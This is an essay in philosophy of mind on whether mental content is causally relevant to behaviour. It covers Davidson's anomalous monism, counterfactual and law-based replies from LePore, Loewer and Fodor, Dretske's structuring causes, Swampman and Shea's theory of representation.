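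He held the last principle because we attribute beliefs under a constraint of rationality. If Ana says that the milk is in the fridge and then opens the oven, we look again at what she believes or wants and try to find an interpretation on which she makes sense, rather than just recording a false prediction. Davidson thought that this constraint had "no echo" in physical theory, so no exceptionless law could tie beliefs to states of the brain.

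He reconciled the principles by proposing that every mental event is a physical event. Ana's coming to believe that there is milk in the fridge falls under a strict law when we describe it in physical terms, but not when we describe it as a belief. He called the position anomalous monism because it holds that there is only one kind of event and that there are no strict laws of the mental as such.

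Frederick Stoutland (1980), Ted Honderich (1982) and Ernest Sosa (1984) argued that this saves mental events as causes but makes their mental properties idle. Honderich's example was some green French pears on a scale. They move the pointer because of their weight, and their being green and French has nothing to do with it. The objection runs:

1. When one event causes another, it does so only in virtue of the properties that a strict law connects with the effect.
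2. No strict law mentions mental properties.
3. So no event causes anything in virtue of its mental properties.

Davidson accepted premise 2, so the charge against him depends on premise 1. That premise goes beyond his own principle, which requires only that some strict law cover the two events. It also seems to rule out too many causes. Striking a match lights it only if the match is dry, there is oxygen and so on, so the law connecting striking with lighting has exceptions. If premise 1 were true, the match would not light in virtue of being struck, and much the same would be true of nearly every cause people cite outside basic physics. Later defenders of Davidson started from this objection and argued that non-strict laws, or facts about what would have happened otherwise, are enough for causal relevance.

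### Why one answer is not enough

If Fodor was right that psychology should use narrow content, then duplicates share their contents and the argument from duplicates fails. But the argument from shape is unaffected, because a mechanism in Ana's brain still matches marks by their shape.

The argument from shape applies only if the brain works on symbols. Stich himself noted that neither his account nor Fodor's fits comfortably with connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units. The replacement argument would apply equally well to such a network, because it relies only on physical copies.

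The argument from definition does not apply if a symbol's content depends on what caused it in the past rather than on what it does now. Being a genuine quarter is similar, since the definition mentions the mint and not the coin's effects. But content of this kind is broad, so the mind resembles a vending machine that accepts counterfeits as readily as real quarters, and the argument from duplicates applies again. A philosopher who tries to avoid this by tying content to present causal role may then face the argument from definition, as with Block's pills.

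Exceptionless psychological laws would defeat only the argument from strict laws. Such a law might connect believing that there is milk in the fridge with walking to the kitchen even if the underlying mechanism worked by comparing the shapes of symbols. The argument from strict laws doesn't depend on any particular theory of content, and it applies to pains as much as to beliefs.

The four arguments also partly conflict. According to the argument from shape, syntax has the causal role, but according to the argument from definition, it may have none. One can consistently accept all their negative conclusions, but not all their accounts of what causes Ana's behavior instead.

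### Davidson's reply

In "Thinking Causes" (1993), Davidson gave an answer that would meet all four arguments at once. They all assume that a cause has its effect in virtue of some of its properties and not others, and he denied this. He held that causation is simply a relation between events. An event can satisfy both a mental and a physical description, and laws cover events only under descriptions, but whether one event causes another does not depend on how anyone describes them. On this view, asking whether Ana's belief moved her as a belief or as a brain event makes no more sense than asking whether it moved her as described in English or in German.

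Kim, Brian McLaughlin and Sosa all replied that Davidson had not answered the question at issue, which was whether an event's mental character made any difference to what it caused. Nobody in the dispute denied that mental events cause physical ones.

I think the critics were right. When a soprano breaks a glass by singing a word, it makes sense to ask whether the glass broke because of the pitch of the note or because of what the word meant, and the answer is the pitch. The question would make no sense if causes never acted in virtue of their properties.

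As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, Davidson could reply that he did not believe in properties in his critics' sense, and thought of the mental and the physical only as two ways of describing events. The question remains, because it can be asked without mentioning properties. Would Ana have gone to the kitchen if no one could truly have described the event in her brain as a belief about milk? Davidson seems to have taken this question seriously himself. In the same paper he sometimes speaks favourably of causally efficacious properties, and he appeals to non-strict laws and to what would have happened otherwise.

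## 1987 to 1995: replies from counterfactuals and non-strict laws

In "Mind Matters" (1987), six years before Davidson's "Thinking Causes", Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer defended him against the argument from strict laws. They thought it confused the question of whether one event causes another with the question of which of the cause's properties the effect depends on. Perhaps one event can cause another only if a strict law covers them both. But to find out which properties matter, one has to ask a counterfactual question, about what would have happened if the cause had lacked them.

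As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their account, one event's being F brings about another event's being G when:

1. The first event causes the second.
2. The first event is F and the second is G.
3. If the first event had not been F, the second would not have been G.
4. The first event's being F and the second's being G are logically and metaphysically independent.

In Ana's case, F is being a belief that there is milk in the fridge, and G is being a walk to the kitchen. Both sides accept conditions 1 and 2. Condition 4 excludes trivial cases, such as the property of being a cause of a walk. Ana's belief seems to satisfy it, because she could have held the belief and stayed on the sofa, and she could have walked to the kitchen for some other reason.

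That leaves condition 3. *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence* applies David Lewis's method for assessing counterfactuals to the mind. The method is to take the possible situations where the "if" part is true that are most like the actual one, and check whether the "then" part is also true in them. If the event in Ana's brain had not been a belief that there was milk in the fridge, she would presumably have believed that the milk had run out, or had no view about it, and stayed where she was. So condition 3 seems to hold. Condition 3 also gives the right answer about Dretske's soprano, because the glass would still have broken if the word had meant something else.

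None of this conflicts with Davidson's claim that there are no strict laws about the mind. Non-strict laws, which hold only other things being equal, are enough to support counterfactuals. The law about striking matches has exceptions, but when a struck match lights, we can be confident that it would not have lit if it had not been struck.

Whether condition 3 holds depends on which alternative situation is most similar to the actual one. If it is one in which Ana's brain is the same but the white liquid in her world is a different compound, she would still have walked, and condition 3 fails. LePore and Loewer's defenders can reasonably answer that replacing all the milk in the world is a much bigger change than altering what Ana noticed at breakfast. But then condition 3 compares Ana with a woman whose brain is in a different state.

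### Screening off

A critic can object that in the alternative where Ana lacks the belief, she also lacks the string IN(MILK, FRIDGE), and perhaps she stays on the sofa only because the string is missing. A fairer test would remove the content and keep the event's physical properties the same. If Ana still walks, the physical properties "screen off" the content.

LePore and Loewer discussed this objection and conceded that mental properties fail the test. When a man decides to turn on the light, he would still flip the switch if the event had the same physical properties but were not a decision. On Davidson's view, the physical properties fall under an exceptionless law that guarantees the movement. Similarly, Twin-Ana's belief is not about milk, but she still walks.

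They answered that the test is too demanding, because physical properties fail it too. Suppose Ana still believes there is milk in the fridge, but the physical basis of her belief changes to the neural pattern her neighbour has when he believes the same thing. Other things being equal, she would still go to the kitchen.

| | The event is a belief that there is milk in the fridge | The event is not such a belief |
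|---|---|---|
| **Ana's actual neural pattern** | She walks (the actual case) | She walks (Twin-Ana) |
| **A different neural pattern** | She walks, other things being equal, according to LePore and Loewer | She probably stays put |

The top row suggests that the neural pattern screens off the content, and the left column suggests that the content screens off the neural pattern. Hardly anyone would conclude from the left column that the neural pattern was irrelevant to Ana's walk, so LePore and Loewer saw no reason to conclude from the top row that the content was irrelevant.

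Louise Antony replied in 1991 that the two cases are not symmetrical, at least if Davidson is right. A strict physical law supports the top row. The bottom left cell needs some regularity about beliefs as such, but Davidson held that mental properties are anomalous. If mental properties place no constraint on what causes what, we cannot tell what Ana's belief would have caused in a different physical form.

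The strength of this point depends on what Davidson's anomalism excludes. He denied only that there are strict psychological laws, and a non-strict law would be enough for the bottom left cell. But Antony's critics would find another asymmetry harder to remove. If somebody replaced only the one pattern in Ana's head with her neighbour's, the new pattern would probably do nothing, because the rest of her brain is adapted to her own. To keep it a belief about milk, we would also have to rebuild the mechanisms that respond to it. The bottom left cell therefore describes a woman with a differently organised brain, whereas Twin-Ana has the same brain as Ana in different surroundings.

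Pierre Jacob adopted LePore and Loewer's defence in 1996. In *Semifactuals and Epiphenomenalism*, Šuster (2001) defended the stricter test against all three. A semifactual is an "even if" statement, such as "Even if Ana's belief had not been about milk, she would have walked to the kitchen." The critics' case depends on such statements being true.

If content is narrow, however, the stricter test is uninformative. Nobody could then have Ana's neural pattern without the content of her belief, so the top right cell is empty. On Lewis's method, a counterfactual whose "if" part is impossible is automatically true, so it would be true both that she would have walked and that she would have stayed on the sofa.

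### A counterfactual with the wrong basis

A variant of the soprano case is a problem for both tests. In it, God has resolved to hold the glass together if her word has any meaning other than the one he requires. The word has that meaning, so he does nothing and the note breaks the glass in the ordinary way.

All four of LePore and Loewer's conditions hold here. The sound causes the breaking, and the glass would have survived if the sound had not had that meaning. The meaning and the breaking are also logically independent, since God could have chosen another policy. The case passes the stricter test too, because if only the meaning changed while the pitch and loudness stayed fixed, God would step in and the glass would survive. Yet the glass broke entirely because of the sound's pitch and loudness.

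LePore and Loewer could accept that the meaning is relevant in this strange world, because whether the glass breaks does depend on it and they claimed to describe only one important kind of causal relevance. That answer is consistent, but it allows a property to make a difference without helping to produce the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the general worry that something in the world must make a counterfactual true, and that this, rather than the counterfactual, decides whether a property is causally relevant. In the variant, God's policy makes the counterfactual true, while in Ana's case what makes it true might be only that the content comes with a string that moves her.

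### Fodor's appeal to laws

In "Making Mind Matter More" (1989), Fodor seems to have agreed that counterfactuals capture one kind of relevance, but he also wanted content to be sufficient for behaviour. On his account, a property is causally responsible for an effect if events fall under causal laws by having that property. The Stanford Encyclopedia's candidate law for the mind is roughly that if someone wants something, believes that she can get it by a certain action, and judges that action to be the best one, then, other things being equal, she will form the intention to perform it and will do so.

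If a law holds only "other things being equal", or "ceteris paribus", the belief seems insufficient for anything, since Ana might faint on the way to the kitchen. Fodor's answer was that a non-strict law makes its antecedent sufficient whenever the ceteris paribus conditions are met. If Ana is awake, her legs work and nothing interrupts her, then her believing, wanting and judging are together enough to get her there. Similarly, a river's meandering is enough to erode its outer banks unless the water is frozen or an engineer has lined the banks with concrete, and geologists do not conclude from such exceptions that meandering is epiphenomenal.

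The two accounts can give different results. Suppose Ana went to the kitchen for milk, but if she had not believed there was any, she would have remembered that her phone was there and gone for that. Condition 3 then fails, although the milk was her reason for going. On Fodor's account, the belief about milk is still responsible, since it caused her to go and falls under the law.

Davidson thought he could use non-strict laws in the same way, but Fodor doubted it. The older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia article traces the exceptions in psychology to outside interference, as when a piece of plaster falls from the ceiling and hits someone about to raise a hand. If anomalism amounts only to this, Davidson can use non-strict laws. But he also argued that we attribute beliefs under a constraint of rationality that has no counterpart in physics, and it is less clear that even a non-strict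 law could connect such attributions with bodily movements.

### How a mechanism can implement a law about content

Fodor still had to deal with the argument from shape. He held that laws outside basic physics always have some mechanism that implements them. We can ask how meandering erodes a bank, and the answer will be about currents and sediment. Laws about content have mechanisms too, and on the computational theory these are syntactic. In Ana's case:

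1. She believes that there is milk in the fridge and wants some. By the law about content, other things being equal, she will go to the fridge.
2. She has the belief and the desire by having the strings IN(MILK, FRIDGE) and HAVE(MILK) stored in the right places.
3. Her matching mechanism, which responds only to shapes, adds GO-TO(FRIDGE) to her plans.
4. The new string sets her legs moving, and the movement is a walk to the fridge.

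A robot could fall under the same law even if its codes were quite different. Fodor agreed with Stich that mental mechanisms are sensitive only to syntax, but he thought such cases showed that the laws of psychology need not be about syntax. This amounts to denying premise 3 of the argument from shape, that a property which makes no difference to any step of a process makes no difference to its outcome.

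In *Psychosemantics* Fodor illustrated the idea with the rough law that tall parents have tall children. Geneticists can explain how this happens using only genetic properties, without mentioning the property of being tall.

The example is a poor one for his purpose, because parents' height is a reliable sign of their children's height but does not cause it. The parents' genes contribute to both, so a couple who are short only because they went hungry as children can expect their own well-fed children to be taller than they are. If the content of a belief were related to behaviour in the same way, the epiphenomenalist would be right. Fodor's 1989 account avoids this result by requiring causal laws, but then we need to know whether laws about content are causal, like the law about rivers, or only reliable, like the one about tall parents. We cannot settle this by finding a mechanism that implements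 them.

### Keeping string and content in step

Step 2 also assumes that having the right string is enough to have the belief. On a theory of broad content it isn't, and by the time of *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) Fodor had given up narrow content. He held that a symbol gets its meaning from lawful connections with things in the world. In his Gifford Lectures, Putnam explains the idea with the word "cat". Cats cause people to produce the word, and Fodor counts this as a non-strict law. Similarly, Ana's mark MILK is about milk because, other things being equal, milk causes her to produce it.

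It is hard to see how computation could implement laws about informational content. Computational properties are internal to the thinker, while informational content is a relation to things outside, and no internal property guarantees an external relation, just as nothing inside a man's body guarantees that he has a brother. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, argued that informational content and the computational theory are inconsistent unless one of the premises behind this reasoning is false.

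Fodor's way out was to ask for less than a guarantee. For psychology to work, he thought, strings and contents only have to match reliably in the world as it is. They could come apart in two ways:

- **The same string with different contents.** This happens on Twin Earth, but the actual world contains no XYZ and no false milk. Fodor held that the laws of psychology need not cover creatures in worlds very unlike ours.
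- **Different strings with the same content.** Oedipus's symbols for Jocasta and for his mother are an example. Fodor replied that people usually find out the identities that matter to their plans, because plans that rest on ignorance of them tend to fail. Oedipus is an exception of the sort that non-strict laws allow.

The book's title refers to another of Putnam's examples. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms. Fodor suggested that people can use an expert much as they use a thermometer, to keep their thoughts in line with the facts.

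This gives psychologists a reason to rely on laws about content. It gives less support to the claim that content is a cause, because in the glass example God also kept meaning and shattering correlated, and the meaning did not break the glass.

### A stricter condition

Gabriel Segal and Elliott Sober argued in "The Causal Efficacy of Content" (1991) that falling under a law is not enough to make a property causally efficacious. They proposed, roughly, that a large-scale property of a cause is efficacious only if the cause's own small-scale properties determine it and laws connect those small-scale properties with the ones that determine the effect.

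A frying pan's temperature meets this condition because the molecular motions that fix the temperature also melt the butter. A mother's height does not meet it as a cause of her child's height, because the arrangement of bone and tissue that makes her tall is not what makes her child tall.

For Ana, the result again depends on the theory of content. If content is narrow, the pattern in her neurons both determines it and moves her legs, so content is efficacious in the same way as temperature. If content is broad, what is inside her does not determine it, so it is not efficacious in this way. Enlarging the cause to include her surroundings would not help, because the cartons of milk Ana saw as a child are not part of the event that gets her off the sofa today.

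### Whether non-strict laws are empty

LePore and Loewer's defence, Fodor's account of causal responsibility and his theory of content all rely on non-strict laws. Some philosophers have suspected that these laws are empty, since "Ana will go to the fridge unless something stops her" looks true whatever she does. Sufficiency also becomes too easy to meet. Given that a poker is hot, its being red is sufficient for it to burn a hand, although its colour has nothing to do with the burn.

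Stephen Schiffer argued against psychological laws of this kind in the journal *Mind* in 1991. He doubted that a "ceteris paribus" clause stands for any list of conditions, even an unwritten one. A belief can have many different physical bases, and the conditions one basis needs to produce the behaviour may differ from those another needs.

Fodor replied in the same issue, proposing that each physical basis of a mental state normally has some further condition that, together with it, is sufficient for the effect. He added that a law can still hold when a basis lacks such a condition, as long as the basis has one for most of the other laws about the same mental state. Fischer reviewed the exchange more than ten years later, found that several proposed ways of settling it fail, and judged that both positions were still persuasive.

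Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey offered a more general reply in 1995. They granted that a non-strict law would be empty if its defenders could excuse any failure just by saying that other things were not equal. So they required that whenever the law fails, some independent factor explains the failure, meaning a factor that also explains something else. They compared the "other things equal" clause to a cheque drawn on other theories, which have to supply that explanation. If Ana stays on the sofa because a piece of plaster has hit her on the head, the plaster also explains the bruise and the hole in the ceiling. If no independent factor explains why she stays, her staying counts against the law.

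John Earman and John Roberts objected in 1999 that Pietroski and Rey's test accepts too many statements. Their example was "Ceteris paribus, all spherical bodies conduct electricity." Whenever a sphere fails to conduct, its molecular structure explains why and also explains much else about it. So the statement passes the test, although being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity. Pietroski and Rey showed how a non-strict law can be open to refutation, but their test does not distinguish the properties responsible for an effect from those that merely accompany it, which is also the problem in the red poker example.

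Strevens (2012), in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*, points out that the regularities of the higher-level sciences mostly result from fairly complex mechanisms that work only under certain enabling conditions, so exceptions are to be expected. By contrast, when a sphere conducts electricity, no mechanism starts from its shape. Another possibility is that the laws themselves are sound and the exceptions arise from how they combine. *Ceteris Paribus Laws, Component Forces* (2008) develops a view of this kind, on which the special sciences have weaker rules for combining influences than physics does. Ana's thirst might draw her to the kitchen while her fear of the neighbour's dog keeps her out of it, and psychology has no exact rule for adding the two.

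Some exceptions occur without any interference. Glynn, in *Is There High-Level Causation?*, argues that philosophers have been too quick to treat all non-strict laws as ceteris paribus laws. A law about large things can also fail because their smallest parts happen to be in a very unlikely arrangement, as a cup of tea could in principle get hotter in a cold room. If psychological laws are like that, then even when nothing interferes with Ana, her belief only makes her walk overwhelmingly likely. It therefore falls slightly short of Fodor's definition, which requires sufficiency.

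### The worry that content rides on other properties

Even if there are non-strict laws about content and the counterfactuals about Ana are true, content might merely accompany the properties that cause behavior. Ana's walk depends on what she believes, but perhaps only because what she believes depends on a physical pattern that moves her. Fodor himself asked what the mechanism was, and he answered in terms of strings rather than their contents.

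Raymont (1999), in *An Idle Threat*, quotes an illustration that Hugh Elliot published in 1912. A man strikes an anvil with a hammer behind a screen, and a light throws the shadows of both onto a wall. Each time the hammer's shadow falls on the anvil's shadow, the audience hears a blow. Elliot thought that anyone watching would mistake the shadow for the cause of the sound, and that states of consciousness are like these shadows.

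Narrow content differs from a hammer's shadow in at least one respect. Putting out the light removes the shadow, but the hammer still rings, so by LePore and Loewer's condition 3 the shadow makes no difference to the sound. No one could remove a narrow content without changing the brain. Broad content is more like the shadow, since Twin-Ana has the same brain state as Ana but a different content.

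Physics adds to the worry. As Loewer (2009) explains in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, if the laws of physics are complete, then those laws and the state of an isolated system at one time together determine its later states, or at least their chances. There then seems to be nothing left for laws about content to determine about where Ana's body goes. Kim developed this idea into his exclusion argument.

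One reply is that content belongs to a pattern of its own. *How to be Psychologically Relevant* argues that if the rational relations among mental properties form a pattern significantly different from the pattern of physical causes, then mental properties have causal powers distinct from those of the physical properties they depend on. It is plausible that the patterns differ, since Ana, her neighbour and a robot all go to the fridge for the same reason, and a description of their internal physics would leave that out. But an epiphenomenalist can accept this and hold that the physical properties produce the rational pattern.

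Raymont argues that causal relevance is just a kind of explanatory relevance, so once content explains Ana's walk, there is no further question about whether it is causally relevant. This would also remove any reason to think that the underlying brain state excludes content from having a causal role. But parents' height predicts their children's height well, and Raymont needs to say, without appealing to the causal role of genes, why it doesn't also explain their children's height.

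## From 1988: Dretske's proposal that meaning explains how behaviour is wired

In a 1990 passage that Lalor quotes, Fred Dretske illustrated the worry about content with a brick that breaks a window. The brick was made in Hoboken, but that has nothing to do with why the window broke.

Dretske proposed an answer in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. LePore, Loewer and Fodor tried to show that content helps to bring about Ana's walk to the kitchen. Dretske accepted that physical events in her brain alone set her legs in motion, but argued that content explains why those events lead to a walk to the kitchen rather than to some other movement or none.

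### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske distinguishes two kinds of cause. A triggering cause sets off an effect, and a structuring cause is what earlier arranged things so that such a trigger has such an effect. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) illustrates this with a heater that comes on when the temperature in a house falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, because it trips the thermostat. A full explanation also mentions the structuring cause, the work of the electrician who wired the thermostat to the heater, because the same cold would have started the washing machine if the thermostat had been wired to that instead. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske, 2004) gives a computer as an example. Moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring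 causes.

Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, imagine a friend whose garage door opens whenever the day gets warm, because he has connected its motor to a thermostat. He may have done this to cool the house, to let the dog out, or as a joke. Two houses could have the same wiring, so that their doors always opened in the same circumstances, even if one owner had installed it to let the dog out and the other as a joke. The explanation of the wiring would then differ between the houses.

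Dretske's proposal bears on Stich's replacement argument, which rests on the assumption that differences between a person and an exact copy are irrelevant to explaining their behaviour. The history of a person's wiring explains how particular triggers came to cause particular movements, even though an exact copy with a different history would respond to those triggers with the same movements.

Dretske thought that when we ask why people do things, we are asking for a structuring cause. He distinguished a person's raising her arm from her arm's going up. If an experimenter pushes a rat's paw onto a lever, the paw moves but the rat has not done anything. For Dretske, a piece of behaviour is a process in which a state inside the animal, C, causes a movement, M. To explain the behaviour is therefore to explain why C causes M, and the structuring cause is what explains this. On this view, even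 if neuroscientists fully explained what triggers M, psychologists could still explain why C causes it.

### How a rat's inner state gets its meaning

Dretske needed something in nature to do the electrician's job without having thoughts of its own, since otherwise the meaning of Ana's states would depend on someone else's. He found it in learning. The raw material is a relation he called indication. A state C indicates a condition F when, given the laws of nature and certain background conditions, F is sure to hold whenever C occurs:

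P(F | C) = 1

A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew vigorously in its fifth year, and in a dry region it may also indicate that a lot of rain fell that year. Indication is not enough for meaning, because beliefs can be false. If a condition C sometimes occurs without F, then C does not indicate F at all.

Lockery and Stich work through Dretske's example of a rat in a box with a light and a lever. Pressing the lever delivers food only while the light is on.

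1. When the light goes on (F), some state C occurs in the rat's brain. C indicates F, but at this stage it has no effect on the rat's paws.
2. Sooner or later the rat happens to press the lever (M) while the light is on, and gets food.
3. The food strengthens the link between C and pressing. States that indicate other things, such as a noise in the corridor, gain no control over the lever, because presses pay only when the light is on.
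4. C has now come to cause M because C indicates F. Dretske called this recruitment.
5. C thereby acquires the function of indicating F, and so represents the light as being on. It can now also misrepresent, if something else sets it off.
6. From then on the light triggers the pressing, and the meaning of C explains why C leads to pressing.

Dretske held that the most basic kind of desire for something is a tendency to strengthen links that lead to it. What the rat wants, in this case food, therefore also helps to explain how its brain came to be arranged.

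Dretske thought that a belief works in the same way, as a kind of inner map "by means of which we steer". Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, gives the example of someone with a state that occurs when cows, and occasionally horses, are present. In the past, fetching a milking stool when this state occurred worked because the animal was a cow. That history explains why the state now makes her fetch a stool rather than a saddle, and it gives the state the content *cow*, although horses still occasionally trigger it.

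Simple nervous systems seem to learn in roughly this way. Lockery and Stich use the sea slug *Aplysia* as their test case. The slug pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. More than 20 sensory neurons respond to touch on the siphon, each to one region. When experimenters paired the firing of one sensory neuron with a shock to the tail, that neuron's connection to the gill's motor neuron grew stronger, while the connection of an unpaired neuron did not. (This is classical conditioning, in which the shock comes whatever the animal does, but here too learning favours one indicator over others.) The slug strengthens connections it already has, unlike an electrician stringing new wires. Lockery and Stich argue that this doesn't matter to Dretske's account, which only has to explain why one connection gained control of the movement and the others did not.

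### What did the wiring

Critics have focused most on the order of events. C acquires its meaning only by coming to cause M. Ludwig argues that C therefore already causes M by the time it has that meaning, so the meaning cannot explain why C came to cause M. On this argument, C came to cause M because it indicated F during the training, and indicating something is not enough for having meaning, since tree rings indicate things too.

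Ludwig also shows the problem by substitution. On Dretske's definition, "C means F" amounts to "C came to cause some movement because it indicated F". Substituting this into "C causes M because C means F" gives "C causes M because C came to cause some movement because it indicated F". The explanation now cites the fact that a certain explanation is correct. That is like saying that a window broke because the explanation of its breaking is that a brick hit it. The window broke because the brick hit it, not because that explanation is correct. Dretske could avoid this by defining "C means F" as only "C indicated F in the past". But then nearly everything would have a meaning, because almost anything that lasts for a while has indicated something.

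Dretske replied to an early version of this objection at a conference in 1991. He said that content still explains behaviour, because it points to the past features that did the causing. This concedes a lot, since something can point to a cause without being one. A plaque beside the heater with the electrician's name on it would point to a structuring cause, but nobody would call the plaque a cause of the heating. Ludwig asks why we do not then simply cite the past indication.

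Hofmann and Schulte (2014) go further in *The structuring causes of behavior*. They argue that Dretske's proposal forces him to distinguish meanings so finely that the result is deeply counterintuitive, and that facts about past indication are better candidates for structuring causes than facts about meaning. But they think the wiring was caused by certain conditions actually occurring together, not by past indication. The sea slug makes this plausible. Its synapse grows stronger because a sensory neuron fired at about the time of a shock. The synapse would have grown just as strong if the same firings had happened by chance, so it makes no difference whether the neuron fires *only* when something touches the siphon.

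A defender of Dretske can answer that flukes seldom repeat. If C reliably indicates F, that explains why C and F kept occurring together throughout the learning. So indication is still part of the causal history, one step further back. This defence does not work for meaning, because C had none until the training was complete.

Jaegwon Kim raised a different difficulty, his exclusion argument. Kim's *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (1991) described Dretske's project as an attempt to show how states with content can cause bodily events. Dretske had avoided the exclusion argument for triggering causes by letting neuroscience explain the movement and content explain the wiring. But neuroscience can explain the wiring as well. The change in the slug's synapse has a chemical explanation that doesn't mention touch, let alone meaning. Ludwig therefore concludes that looking for structuring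 causes does not free reasons from competition with neurophysiology.

In 1991 Dretske conceded that his book had conflated two problems. The first was how psychological explanations can hold alongside neural ones. The second was how a meaning that depends on things outside the brain can explain anything the brain does, and he agreed that his account should mainly address this one. Others still apply his distinction to the first problem. *The Causal Role(s) of Intentions*, for example, uses it to argue that physical and mental explanations may complement each other.

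Dretske's account does make progress on the problem he chose. The training depended on a connection between C and a light outside the rat, so facts about the rat's surroundings helped to shape its brain. Dretske still held this view in 2004, when he argued in a paper that representational facts can be structuring causes of behaviour even though biological events trigger it. His 2010 handbook chapter, *Triggering and Structuring Causes*, is about this distinction.

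### This walk, now

Someone who asks why Ana went to the kitchen seems to be asking about today's walk, not about how her brain came to be arranged years ago. Figdor (2003), in *Can mental representations be triggering causes?*, reports that many critics therefore thought Dretske had explained the wrong thing. He explained why a *type* of state causes a *type* of movement, but they wanted to know what content contributes each time a particular state causes a particular movement.

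The complaint is partly unfair. The electrician's work is one of the causes of the heater coming on this evening, since without it the cold would not have turned the heater on. Ana's early dealings with milk and fridges are likewise among the causes of today's walk. But those dealings are in the past, and the critics were asking about the content her belief has today.

Dretske did not reduce a piece of behaviour to the bodily movement in it. Figdor argues that this non-reductive metaphysics extends to states with content, and so gives them the missing causal role in each particular case. But if a mental state is more than its physical basis, we still face Kim's question of what it adds to the causal work of that basis.

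Ludwig also objects that the same belief can lead to different behaviour, depending on what else a person believes and wants. If he believes you have insulted him, he may insult you back, hit you, plot your downfall or do nothing. Ana's belief about the milk leads her to walk to the kitchen this week, but next week the same belief may lead her to ring her flatmate to say there is no need to buy any. If her state got its content by coming to cause walks to the kitchen, that content does not help to explain the phone call.

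Ludwig considers a repair to Dretske's proposal in which learning recruits a state for a whole role among other beliefs and desires. He doubts that reinforcement could do this, because a reward strengthens links according to what reaches the animal's senses, whereas a belief's role depends on what it and the other states are about.

The difficulty is worse if thoughts are strings of symbols. Ana may believe for the first time that there is a harmonica in the freezer, and go straight there to get it. Nothing in her past has recruited that string to cause any behaviour. Dretske could say that learning recruited the separate symbols and the rule that combines them, but the rat's training, which links one state to one movement, is a poor model for that kind of learning.

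It is also unclear which content the training fixes. Birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies that taste foul. They then also avoid viceroys, which look like monarchs but taste fine, and the occasional harmless monarch. Lockery and Stich argue that on Dretske's rule the bird's inner state must represent foul-tasting monarchs, because eating those taught the bird to avoid them. By the same reasoning, if a rat gets food for only some of its presses in the light, its state represents only the flashes that came with food, though the rat cannot tell these flashes from the rest. If instead the state represents whatever sets it off, the bird can never be mistaken. Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske's states are poor models of human belief, because conditioning does not draw distinctions as fine as the one between Oedipus's beliefs about Jocasta and his beliefs about his mother. They do think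 Dretske found something useful for explaining how animals adapt.

### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns it into an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, which philosophers call Swampman, would greet Davidson's friends and appear to write philosophy. Davidson held that it would have no thoughts, because its words and states would have no history of contact with the things they seem to be about.

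Dretske's account has the same consequence. Suppose lightning produces Swamp-Ana. Her brain contains the string IN(MILK, FRIDGE), and she walks to the fridge and opens it. Learning has never recruited any of her states for anything, so none of them means anything, and a belief that there was milk is not why she went to the fridge.

Many people find this incredible. Ludwig asks readers to suppose they have become convinced that someone, perhaps themselves, has existed for exactly five minutes. He says they would still happily explain what that person did by citing reasons, so explanations by reasons cannot be about learning histories. He recognises that a follower of Dretske will say this begs the question, and answers that how easily we imagine the case is itself evidence. It is fairly weak evidence, because people could easily imagine water that was not H₂O before chemists found out what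 water is.

The Swamp-Ana case does less damage to Dretske's claim about causes. It shows that a body can make the right movements without any content, but Dretske never held that content triggers the movements. Only luck explains why Swamp-Ana's string leads her to a fridge and not to a coal shed, whereas the explanation for Ana includes her string's connection to milk.

### Shea's successor account

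Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argued that Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining correlation with function fails, but that parts of the failure point towards a better theory. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, develops a theory of this general kind. He limits it to the sort of unconscious processes that cognitive scientists study, such as a rat's navigation system, and leaves beliefs and desires aside.

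Shea's theory has three main ingredients:

- **Stabilised functions.** A system produces a certain outcome because producing it had good consequences in the past. The outcome may have helped the system's ancestors to survive and breed, brought rewards in learning, or simply kept the organism going. Human design can also supply a function.
- **Robustness.** The system reaches the outcome from many starting points and in varying circumstances.
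- **Exploitable relations.** Inner states bear relations to the surroundings that are useful for reaching the outcome. The usual relation is correlation, although a map-like match of structure will also do.

On Shea's account, a state has content when its correlation with some condition helps to explain how the system reaches an outcome that is both stabilised and robust. This correlation can be much looser than Dretske's indication, because a state C carries information about F whenever P(F | C) differs from P(F). If a rustle in the grass raises the chance of a snake from one in a thousand to one in fifty, a mouse has good reason to heed it, but on Dretske's definition the rustle does not indicate a snake.

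Shea gives the example of a device that rolls along a line and needs to recharge its battery at a power source at point 10. One register in the device tracks its distance from the start of the line, and another tracks its distance from the power source. If someone moves the device to point 4, the registers read 4 and 6, and it rolls forward 6 and recharges. If a fault makes the first register read 2 too low, the device stops at 12 and its battery runs down. Shea holds that this is the typical pattern of explanation by content, in which correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure.

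But stopping at 12 counts as a failure only because of the device's history. The device still runs, and still heads for point 10, because it has recharged there before. Suppose an earthquake happened to assemble an exact duplicate, which developed the same fault before it had ever recharged. Nothing would determine whether it had missed its target or acquired a new one. Shea concludes that the duplicate has no representations at the start but will acquire them after it has recharged a few times. On theories that rely on evolution alone, it would never have any. He adds that a swamp human, a person duplicated by chance, might have contentful thoughts from the start, since other factors, perhaps including consciousness, may fix the content of thoughts.

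Shea also extends Dretske's scheme to inherited behaviour. Dretske thought that natural selection among an animal's ancestors could not give its states the kind of explanatory role that learning gives them, so his account does not cover a moth that dives when it hears a bat without having learned to. Shea's account covers the moth if its dive is robust.

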